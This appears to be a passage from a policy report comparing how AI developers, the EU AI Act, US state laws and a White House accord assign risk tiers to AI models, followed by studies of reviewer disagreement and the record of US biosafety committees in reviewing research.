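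Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Their findings can change a company's decision, but the institutes don't assign the tier.

### What the thresholds measure

The developers' biological thresholds sound alike. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that can help people with low to medium resources, "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale."

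Anthropic and OpenAI mainly ask what a model could help a beginner do. Google DeepMind also asks how much extra harm would follow, which can lead to a different tier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines the same contrast in cybersecurity, using OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework. It concludes that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

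To put the thresholds on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues proposed estimating expected harm for each route to an attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. An evaluator then multiplies this by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower for one restricted to vetted users, and possibly higher for one that anyone can download and modify.

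Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt some attack, that a success kills 1,000 people, and that a new model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Expected deaths rise from 100 a year to 300, so the model adds 200. If the developer restricts the model to vetted customers and the exposure factor falls to 0.1, the model adds 20 deaths a year. A threshold based on ability would put the model in the same tier in both cases, but one based on harm might put it in a lower tier when access is restricted. Whoever assigns a tier based on harm therefore needs to know the release plan as well as the test results, and the developer knows that plan best.

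Anterola and colleagues wanted to turn each company's wording into a minimum standard that outsiders could check. For cybersecurity, they made an illustrative calculation based largely on their own assumptions. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any number. They also noted that companies often rely on private tests. An outside auditor who doubted a developer's biological tier would have no agreed figure to compare it with and might not be able to repeat the test.

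The developers don't all track the same dangers. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company put off defining one in 2025 and dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, though it still tests for the ability. Anthropic would therefore have no cyber tier for a model like Astra. METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, compared 12 published safety policies in 2025 and found thresholds of any kind in only nine.

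### The European Union's procedure for powerful models

The EU's AI Act takes one classification decision out of the developer's hands. It creates a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", for models whose abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model enters the category, and can leave it, through these steps:

1. The law presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
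2. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that the model will meet it.
3. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. The Commission decides, and if it rejects the argument the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, including one that took less computation to train. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.
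5. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model belongs in the category or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert.
6. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses to lift the designation, the provider can ask again six months later.

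Like the old American list of 15 pathogens and toxins, the computation rule is quick to apply but can miss dangerous cases. Computation is only a rough guide to ability, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. To catch what the rule misses, the Commission can designate smaller models and the panel can issue alerts. The provider still makes the first count of computation, so the Commission depends on honest records or on someone noticing an unreported model.

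Providers in the category must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, run its own evaluations and impose fines. A provider that disagrees with a designation can also challenge it in the EU courts.

But the legal category has no levels inside it. It includes any model that took enough computation to train, whether that model can barely help a biology student or could replace a weapons specialist. Companies do the finer ranking themselves. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, each developer defines its own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. Developers must justify those tiers to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them. The Commission therefore decides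 whether a model needs close supervision, but the company is the first to judge whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon.

### How providers can classify a use out of the high-risk tier

The AI Act treats particular uses of AI differently from powerful models. It lists areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing in which AI systems generally count as high-risk. A provider can decide that its own product is an exception if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for deviations from past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. A program that files job applications by date might be an exception, but one that ranks applicants would not. A system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

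The provider has to write down its reasons before putting the product on the market and show them to national authorities on request. An authority that suspects a mistake can investigate, reclassify the product and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. The EU has postponed the duties for these uses until December 2027, so this procedure has no track record yet.

The maker of a very large model therefore has to convince the Commission that the model belongs in a lower tier, while the maker of a hiring tool can move its own product to a lower tier and leave an official to find any error. One practical reason for the difference is that few companies train the largest models, but a great many sell software for hiring or lending. The procedure for hiring tools resembles the attestations that US biologists must now make, but without random audits.

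### State laws in California and New York

Neither of the two main American state laws lets officials set a model's risk tier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they define and test thresholds for catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part.

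Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must regularly send the office summaries of risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 has some force because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A company that ignored its own threshold could face a penalty, but a company that set the threshold too high would not, provided it described the threshold honestly. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a vague promise is harder to break. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and explain the change.

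New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To enforce that, the state would have had to contest a company's judgment about how dangerous its model was. Governor Kathy Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to California's and dropped the prohibition.

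### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI of all kinds. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

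The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

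None of these commitments requires an auditor to assign or confirm a tier. The company hires the auditor, which raises a question about independence, and Stan noted that the auditor has no deadline for finishing its work. The internal standards are due a month after the auditor must be in place, so an auditor who started on time would at first have little to audit against except the company's existing framework. The accord could still affect tiers if auditors used their access to check whether the evaluations support the company's rating, but it leaves that to the contract each company signs.

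### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic argues in its own policy that third parties, rather than developers, should probably determine which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. The company presents this as a goal for the whole industry and doesn't bind itself to it.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic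 has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's.

Amodei's outline would change who has access to the evidence as well as who makes the decision. An evaluator working inside the company can see failed tests, internal arguments and models the public doesn't know about, while an outside reader of a Risk Report sees only what the company chose to include. The US government would also be able to block training, much as the British regulator can withhold consent for the most dangerous genetic modification work. But the outline is early and doesn't settle whether a public body would assign capability tiers itself or review the ones that developers assign.

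Amodei warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Stanton suggested that legislation might have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. So far, Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

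David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A large developer can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, so expensive requirements might protect Anthropic's position even if they also made AI safer. Limits on pace could also protect whoever is ahead when they begin.

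The strength of the cost argument depends on which developers a law would cover. California's law exempts developers with revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. An exemption like California's would address much of the complaint about start-ups, but not the complaint that the leading developers would be writing rules for their closest rivals.

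Capture could also happen after a law passed. Most people who know how to test advanced models work for the developers or depend on them for access, so a new regulator would probably begin by borrowing the companies' thresholds and tests. This is a serious problem for any plan to move tier decisions to the government, but it is a weak argument for keeping the current system, in which developers already write the thresholds, run the tests and decide the results. An AI company that rates its own product also has a stronger interest in the rating than NIH had in the 1970s, when critics objected to its double role.

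### Who does what in each system

The table shows the arrangements as of early December 2026, excluding proposals. For the two American state laws, it shows who assigns the tiers in the frameworks those laws require.

| System | Who measures | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company specialists, sometimes with outside testers | The specialists, in a draft Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust can withhold approval when the case rests largely on marginal risk |
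| OpenAI | Company staff, sometimes with outside testers | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Company staff | Staff, through a response plan and a safety case | Internal governance bodies | Nobody named in the framework |
| EU: general-purpose models | The provider counts training operations; the Commission can run its own evaluations | The provider, in its notification; the scientific panel, through alerts | The Commission, starting from the legal presumption | EU courts |
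| EU: high-risk uses (duties start December 2027) | The provider | The provider | The provider, if it claims an exception | National authorities |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer | The developer | No state official, though the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework |
| White House Accord | Internal safety team and hired auditor | Not specified | The company | Nobody outside the company; a board committee reviews compliance |

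## Do qualified reviewers give the same case the same tier?

Experienced reviewers often disagree about borderline cases. In the most direct test, biosecurity specialists read identical files on four real projects. They disagreed about how risky the projects were and what precautions were needed. For two of the projects, they also disagreed about whether the team should stop. Reviewers tend to agree more when a case is clear or when written criteria specify exactly what to look for.

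### An experiment with four biology projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, recruited 18 experienced reviewers of biological risk and 49 students. The study used projects from the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams spend a summer on synthetic biology projects of their own design.

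| Project | Intended benefit | Possible misuse | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Protect crops by having insects spread viruses that attack harmful bacteria | Spreading harmful viruses of the same kind | 2 of 8 |
| Non-canonical amino acids | Design proteins from building blocks that natural proteins lack | New toxins, or DNA orders that slip past safety screening | None |
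| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | Making other pathogens deadlier by the same methods | None |
| Psilocybin | Make a psychedelic drug cheaply for mental health research | Theft and illegal drug use | 1 of 8 |

Each participant worked alone from a packet of four to eight pages, condensed from the team's own safety form. The packet left out iGEM's verdict on the project. Participants answered questions about the size and likelihood of possible harms and benefits, and then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. The questions were adapted from the US government's 2014 guidance on dual-use research.

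Participants also considered eight safeguards: more training, closer monitoring, better biosafety, better security, a check on existing countermeasures, a plan for communicating the results responsibly, a change to the experiment, and stopping it. Greene and colleagues counted a participant as endorsing a safeguard if the participant said the team should "seriously consider" it or shouldn't continue without it. Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project.

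The experts disagreed about all three decisions that go into assigning a tier. On coverage, Greene and colleagues gave them the government's definition of dual-use research of concern and asked what share of current synthetic biology research could meet it. Their answers ranged from 3% to 100%. On the tier itself, the experts' ratings of two projects covered four of the five points on the scale. On safeguards, two randomly chosen experts agreed 60% of the time on whether to endorse a given measure. For Insect vectors they agreed 50% of the time, the same rate as if each had tossed a coin.

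Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to change or stop a project, but few experts wanted to do either. Two people who each chose such measures at random 11% of the time would agree just as often. On the six milder safeguards, agreement was 53%.

Chance could also explain most of the overall 60% agreement. Experts endorsed an average of 2.43 of the eight safeguards, or about 30%. Two people picking 30% of the safeguards at random would both endorse a given one about 9% of the time and both reject it about 48% of the time, so they would agree roughly 58% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.05.

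Greene and colleagues didn't report a kappa, so this is a rough calculation from their published averages. It pools the safeguards, projects and experts, as though every expert endorsed every measure at the same rate. Pooling probably overstates the experts' agreement, because it counts their shared view that a team rarely needs to stop as agreement beyond chance.

The experts disagreed with one another about risk roughly as much as the students did, although with so few experts the study could have missed a modest difference. On average, experts rated the projects 2.32 for risk and endorsed 2.43 safeguards for each, while students rated them 2.93 and endorsed 3.61. The widest gap was over Psilocybin, which experts rated 1.80 and students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the groups may have had different views on whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so,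 a sentence in the instructions clarifying this could have removed much of the gap.

Answering the government's questions hardly changed the students' average rating either. They rated each project after reading the packet and again after answering the questions. Some students may have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, which an average would hide. The experts gave only one rating, so nobody knows whether the questions would have changed their minds.

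The experts may have been wrong even where they agreed. Participants gave the Immune escape project the lowest average risk rating, and no expert wanted to stop it. The team had engineered a kill switch to limit the fungus's spread but hadn't dealt with possible misuse. iGEM regards the project as a near miss, and in 2019 it added new policies on gain-of-function work, though iGEM may have overestimated the risk.

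US rules at the time didn't require a formal dual-use review of any of these projects, because none involved a listed pathogen, toxin or type of experiment. The July 2026 policy no longer relies on a list of agents, so reviewers will have to make more judgments like the ones these experts disagreed on.

### What the disagreement means for a panel of five

US universities assess dual-use risk with an institutional review entity (IRE) of at least five people, so the verdict may depend on who is on it. Greene and colleagues treated their experts as a sample of a larger pool and calculated how often five people drawn from it at random would include nobody who wanted to stop the project. In the Insect vectors case, 25% of the experts would have stopped it, so each person drawn has a 75% chance of being someone who wouldn't. The chance that none of the five would stop it is 0.75⁵, or 23.7%.

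| | Insect vectors | Psilocybin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who would stop the project | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| Chance that a panel of five includes none of them | 23.7% | 51.3% |
| Smallest panel that brings this chance below 10% | 9 members | 18 members |
| Plausible range for the true share of experts (95% confidence interval) | 3% to 65% | 0.3% to 53% |
| Chance of a miss on a panel of five, across that range | 0.5% to 85% | 2% to 98% |

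The 23.7% and 51.3% are Greene and colleagues' figures, and the rows below them extend their calculation. The ranges are very wide because the shares come from just eight people, so the numbers 9 and 18 are too uncertain to determine a committee's size. The calculation does show that adding members is a slow way to capture a minority view, especially a rare one. Even for the two projects that none of the eight experts wanted to stop, the true share of experts who would stop them could still be around 30%.

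A panel can outvote a dissenter. If 25% of experts would stop a project, a panel of five chosen at random, voting by majority without talking first, would stop it about 10% of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite results about 19% of the time, half the 38% rate for two individual experts.

Real panels also talk before they decide, so a well-informed dissenter might persuade the other four. But Greene and colleagues warn that when members start out in agreement, discussion tends to make them more confident. Universities also don't pick members at random, and colleagues at one university may share an outlook, which would make a missing view more likely than the table shows.

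### Would real committees agree more?

Greene and colleagues think their study may overstate the disagreement in real reviews. Their experts worked alone, whereas a committee can pool what its members know about topics such as the abilities of terrorists or how often promising biology projects fail. The experts couldn't question the project teams, and several complained that they had too little information. The projects were also borderline, because iGEM bars work that needs biosafety level 3 or 4, which excludes the most obviously dangerous projects, and the researchers chose projects that raised some concern.

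Kappa depends on which cases reviewers are given. If four projects carry much the same risk, reviewers have few differences to detect, and even careful ones will produce a kappa close to zero. Adding one plainly harmless project and one plainly dangerous one would probably have raised it considerably. The near-zero kappa therefore reflects how experts handle hard cases, and Greene and colleagues believe that most synthetic biology raises little or no dual-use concern.

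The study could have hidden disagreement because it counted experts as endorsing a safeguard whether they thought it essential or only worth serious consideration. On a real committee, experts who differed in this way might argue at length.

Research on grant review supports the idea that clear cases are easier to score consistently. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked 605 experienced reviewers to score summaries of invented grant applications on six scales. Consistency, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for an application with no weaknesses but 0.26 to 0.28 for applications with a risky plan, a risky investigator or both.

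Eighty-three of the reviewers scored the same summaries again two weeks later. Their consistency with their own earlier scores averaged 0.52 for the strong application and between 0.31 and 0.47 for the weaker ones. Some of the apparent disagreement between reviewers may therefore come from each reviewer's own inconsistency. These reviewers were judging scientific merit, though, and people might be more consistent when judging danger.

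The closest evidence on how whole committees behave comes from animal research, where local committees approve experiments much as institutional biosafety committees do. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) describes a 2001 study by Scott Plous and Harold Herzog, in which 50 American committees took part in second reviews of real proposals that a committee had already judged. The second verdict had no significant relation to the first. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* quotes the study's finding that agreement "did not exceed chance levels."

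The result is evidence against the idea that discussion alone makes committees consistent. However, the study is 25 years old, and animal committees have to weigh suffering against scientific value, which is partly a moral question. A 1989 study by Rebecca Dresser, summarized by Varga, suggests that the inconsistency comes from this weighing. Thirty-two committees reviewed four invented proposals and mostly agreed on the need to reduce the animals' pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the experiments were justified.

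Plous and Herzog also found that reviewers differed significantly on every point they rated in the proposals except the pain the animals were likely to feel. That was the only point for which the reviewers had detailed categories.

### How national lists differ

Published lists of risk groups avoid some of this disagreement, because every laboratory that uses a given list starts from the same group. But lists can differ between countries, as they do for the monkey virus SIV. They also differ for dengue virus, which NIH puts in group 2 and the European Union's list for protecting workers from biological agents puts in group 3. Most people recover from dengue, but it can kill and has no specific drug treatment, so an authority's choice may depend on how much weight it gives to the worst cases.

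Anyone can compare two national lists and see where they differ, but two universities may never find out that they reached opposite verdicts on the same unlisted experiment.

### Sorting AI systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by use: prohibited, high-risk, subject to transparency duties, and low-risk. Its list of high-risk uses should help reviewers apply the tiers consistently.

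Early results were discouraging. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) classified 106 business systems (the count is from the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, 2024) under drafts of the Act then under negotiation. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier. It could not place the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute attributes some of the unclear results to missing product details, so the wording of the law wasn't the only problem.

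Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. The 2023 study didn't cover the final law's exceptions for minor tasks. On May 19, 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk (DLA Piper, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, 2026).

The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, completed shortly before those guidelines came out, applied the final law to 628 German start-ups. Five language models voted on the tier of each product, and two human reviewers then checked the result. They couldn't classify 69 (11%) of the start-ups. That is much lower than 40%, but the sample and method had changed as well as the law.

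Many of the hard cases depended on where a customer would use the product. Software that analyzes documents may be high-risk in a hiring department and low-risk in marketing. A program that predicts when machines will break down may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind farm, because wind turbines can count as critical infrastructure. Two reviewers who assumed different customers could both read the law correctly and still choose different tiers.

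The human reviewers changed the models' label for 58 of the 559 start-ups they could classify, lowering the tier in 57 cases. The institute concluded that its software tended to set tiers too high. Alternatively, reviewers who see a low label first may be less likely to look for reasons to raise it. The institute didn't report how often its two reviewers agreed before discussing a case, so their consistency is unknown.

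Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, collected separate verdicts from five AI ethics experts on the risk tiers of two open-source systems. All five gave the high-risk tier to a tool that ranks job applicants, a use close to an example in the law. The other system marks out organs and tissues in medical scans and also predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one couldn't tell, so only three of the ten pairs of experts agreed.

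The researchers had chosen the scan tool because its status was open to dispute, and the experts were not lawyers. But all five saw a computer program's answer, "high-risk," before giving their own, which should have made their answers more alike. Two of them, including one who chose high-risk, commented that the tool's documentation alone didn't support applying the rule that had put it in that tier.

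Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, looked for the causes of such confusion among 78 employees of a large company, who classified AI systems using an online questionnaire. Researchers watched eleven of them. Several of these chose the wrong tier because they considered how someone might misuse a system when the question was about its intended purpose. Others struggled with the term "safety component," which can decide whether a system is high-risk and which the AI Act defines differently from some other EU laws. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of these named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment. In both groups, employees classified different systems from one another, so we can't tell from this study how often two people would give the same system the same tier.

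Even people with similar training can read the Act differently. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters with a shared professional background sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. They agreed most about which requirements concern documentation and least about which address risks specific to AI, where they needed more judgment. Assigning a tier is a different task, but it requires reading the same kind of text.

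### When written criteria help

Detailed criteria can produce very high agreement. *SciHazard* (2026), a set of test questions about dangerous science, sorts its questions into five hazard levels. A reviewer rates each question on two four-step scales, one of which rates its purpose from defense to outright weapon-making, and a fixed rule converts the two ratings into a hazard level. On 360 questions from 12 fields, a committee of three AI models gave the same level as human experts 91% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.96. This result doesn't show how closely two human experts would have agreed with each other.

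The fixed rule can also produce consistent mistakes. A question with a defensive purpose always gets the lowest level, whatever its position on the other scale, so two reviewers will give the same wrong level to a question that someone has disguised as defensive.

A rubric helps less when reviewers disagree about what good judgment is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists shared instructions and an eight-factor rubric, but their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

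Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put immediate safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Each applied their own priorities fairly consistently. Averaging their ratings gives a score that may match nobody's view of the reply. Three people are too few to represent psychiatry, but the study shows that expert training and a common form don't guarantee agreement.

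Other raters have agreed more closely using a simple scale. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of AI replies on five points, from "not at all" to "extremely," and their agreement was generally strong. Agreement varied with the model that wrote the replies. Some models wrote replies that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless, while others wrote more ambiguous ones.

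These studies suggest that criteria work best when they depend on something a reviewer can look up or observe, such as a category of pain, and less well when the reviewer must decide how much risk is acceptable. Greene and colleagues drew a similar distinction between differences in knowledge, which better background material could reduce, and differences in values, which would remain.

### How AI developers apply their thresholds

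*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. To check whether AI tiers meet this standard, a developer could give the same test results to two teams that don't confer and compare their verdicts, which would cost little compared with training a model. The leading developers don't appear to have published such a comparison.

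Their publications suggest that their biological thresholds would do poorly. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower of its two biological thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues report in their July comparison of developers' policies. The higher threshold at the time covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, taken "at face value," those words already described its new Claude Opus 4.7 and many existing models. But it concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the danger the policy was meant to address.

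An outside auditor with the same evidence and the same policy could have put the model in the higher tier by reading the sentence as written, though Anthropic may well have been right about the danger. By July, Anthropic's policy described the higher threshold as replacing world-leading specialists, which is narrower than giving significant help.

Developers have also handled doubt differently. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, as a precaution. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5 as High without "definitive evidence." Google DeepMind decided in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold. These were different models, and Google DeepMind's threshold also requires additional expected harm, so all three decisions could have been correct. An outsider can't easily tell whether the decisions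 differed because of the models or the companies' standards.

Cybersecurity offers a closer comparison, because evaluators ran two models on the same test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026. OpenAI rated it High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access program. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts when Britain's AI Security Institute tested it. Anterola and colleagues judged that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the model that did better on this test received no tier and the result triggered no safeguards, though Anthropic could still take precautions by choice.

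The companies' rules caused this difference, so two perfectly consistent reviewers would have reproduced it if each had followed a different company's policy. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cybersecurity: any model that completes the simulated attack even once, within a set computing budget, would need stronger safeguards. Both models would have met that threshold. Two auditors would be unlikely to disagree about whether a model had finished, but they could disagree about whether the test was a good one, since success on a simulated network doesn't show how often a model would succeed against a real company defending itself.

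## Do review committees carry out the reviews they are responsible for?

Many US biosafety committees carry out their reviews, but for decades some rarely met, and a few existed only on paper. The experts who disagreed about the four student projects had read the files, but a committee may never review a project, either because nobody sends it or because the committee doesn't look at what it receives.

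Clearer criteria might help a committee that assigns the wrong risk tier, but they don't help one that never reviews the work. In 2005 and 2006, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison handled complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at biosafety level 3, with their committee's approval. In *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (2007), Hammond says NIH's guidelines required level 4 because nobody had permanently removed the copies' ability to produce live virus. If so, the committee reviewed the work but got the tier wrong. The University of Georgia's committee was responsible for a federal poultry laboratory where scientists were reviving genes from the 1918 pandemic flu, but it never reviewed those experiments. Hammond found no sign that the committee had met at all before March 2006.

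### What committee chairs told GAO in 1987

In May 1987 GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 biosafety committees registered with NIH. GAO promised confidentiality, and 261 chairs (84%) replied. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) concluded that the committees had generally complied with NIH's guidelines.

At institutions that had to follow the guidelines, which GAO called the public sector, a quarter of committees reported holding no full meeting about recombinant DNA in the previous 24 months. Nearly all those institutions had done recombinant DNA research during that time. At companies, most of which had registered voluntarily, 9% of committees reported holding no such meeting.

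A committee that held no meetings may still have been doing its work, because by 1987 NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from review, and some committees voted by mail or telephone. But 44% of public-sector chairs who answered the question said that the chair sometimes decided alone on projects that did need review.

GAO also asked committee chairs whether research that needed approval might be going on without the committee's knowledge. Among the chairs, 35% in the public sector and 26% at companies thought this at least somewhat likely. To test how much the chairs knew, GAO used an earlier study that had identified 25 universities where researchers were thinking of releasing genetically engineered organisms outdoors within five years. At 16 of them, the chair reported that the committee had reviewed no such proposal and didn't expect one in the next two years. Some of the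 researchers may have dropped their plans, but it's unlikely that all of them had.

That summer, a project at Montana State University began before the university's biosafety committee had reviewed it. Gary Strobel, a professor there, wanted to test whether an altered bacterium could protect elm trees from Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told him that he needed its approval first. He treated 14 trees on campus anyway, and asked the committee for a review nearly four weeks later. The committee's chair had written to every department asking about such projects, but Strobel hadn't answered.

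The committee eventually decided that EPA's rules applied but that NIH's guidelines probably didn't, because the strain didn't seem to contain recombinant DNA. The university's president reprimanded Strobel, and EPA imposed sanctions that one of its officials called mild. The chair told GAO that leniency in a low-risk case would encourage researchers to decide for themselves which experiments needed review.

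### Hammond's request for minutes

GAO had relied on what chairs said about their own committees. Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, asked for documents instead. NIH's guidelines require institutions to give the public their committees' minutes on request. In January 2004 he faxed committees across the country asking for the minutes of their last two meetings.

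Hammond published his results in 2004 as *Mandate for Failure*. Earlier that year, a student newspaper, The UCSD Guardian, summarized them in *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. That article puts the number of committees at 439, while Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) puts it at 390. The Guardian reported Hammond's finding that fewer than 5% of committees gave the public an "adequate" view of their work. This is a judgment about openness, and a secretive committee may still review its projects carefully.

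*Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, Field's 2005 article for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, reports that about four in five universities replied, compared with 45% of biotechnology companies. Only two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed a committee reviewing research.

Several universities said they had reviewed projects without holding meetings. Rockefeller University told Field that its committee had reviewed 161 projects in four and a half years, mostly by email, though it had only one set of minutes. The Medical College of Wisconsin reported 222 reviews but could document them only with approval letters. Members may have read every proposal, but when they reply separately by email, they don't have to answer each other's objections, and outsiders can't check whether they read anything.

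Some other institutions had misleading records. A biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii admitted that he had written two sets of minutes from memory for Hammond. Utah State University listed at least 48 projects as approved by its committee, but Hammond found that the committee first met only after he asked for its minutes. AlphaVax, a vaccine company with about $42 million in NIH grants, put a memo on file in July 2006 stating that its committee had "met and reviewed" a change to a project, but the company conceded that the committee hadn't met since May 2003.

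The clearest evidence of missing review is an institution's admission. After Hammond complained to NIH about The Institute for Genomic Research, later part of the Venter Institute, the agency asked whether the institute's committee was reviewing research. The institute replied that nine projects had not been properly registered or reviewed. They included work with the genomes of the bacteria that cause plague and glanders, although none involved large quantities of a pathogen. The committee then reviewed the nine projects in January 2005, and NIH closed the case. When Hammond asked again in July 2006, the committee had no minutes of any later meeting.

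NIH's staff thought that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines. The agency sent two memos in 2004 to clarify them, and Tulane and Rockefeller universities then began holding meetings in person. NIH preferred persuasion to punishment. Field reported that its biotechnology office had cut off an institution's funds only once in nearly 30 years, over a professor who took a gene therapy study abroad to avoid review.

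Some companies responded to pressure by leaving the system. In November 2006 Hammond filed complaints about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to give him minutes. By September 2007, eight had provided some minutes and 17 had taken themselves off NIH's register.

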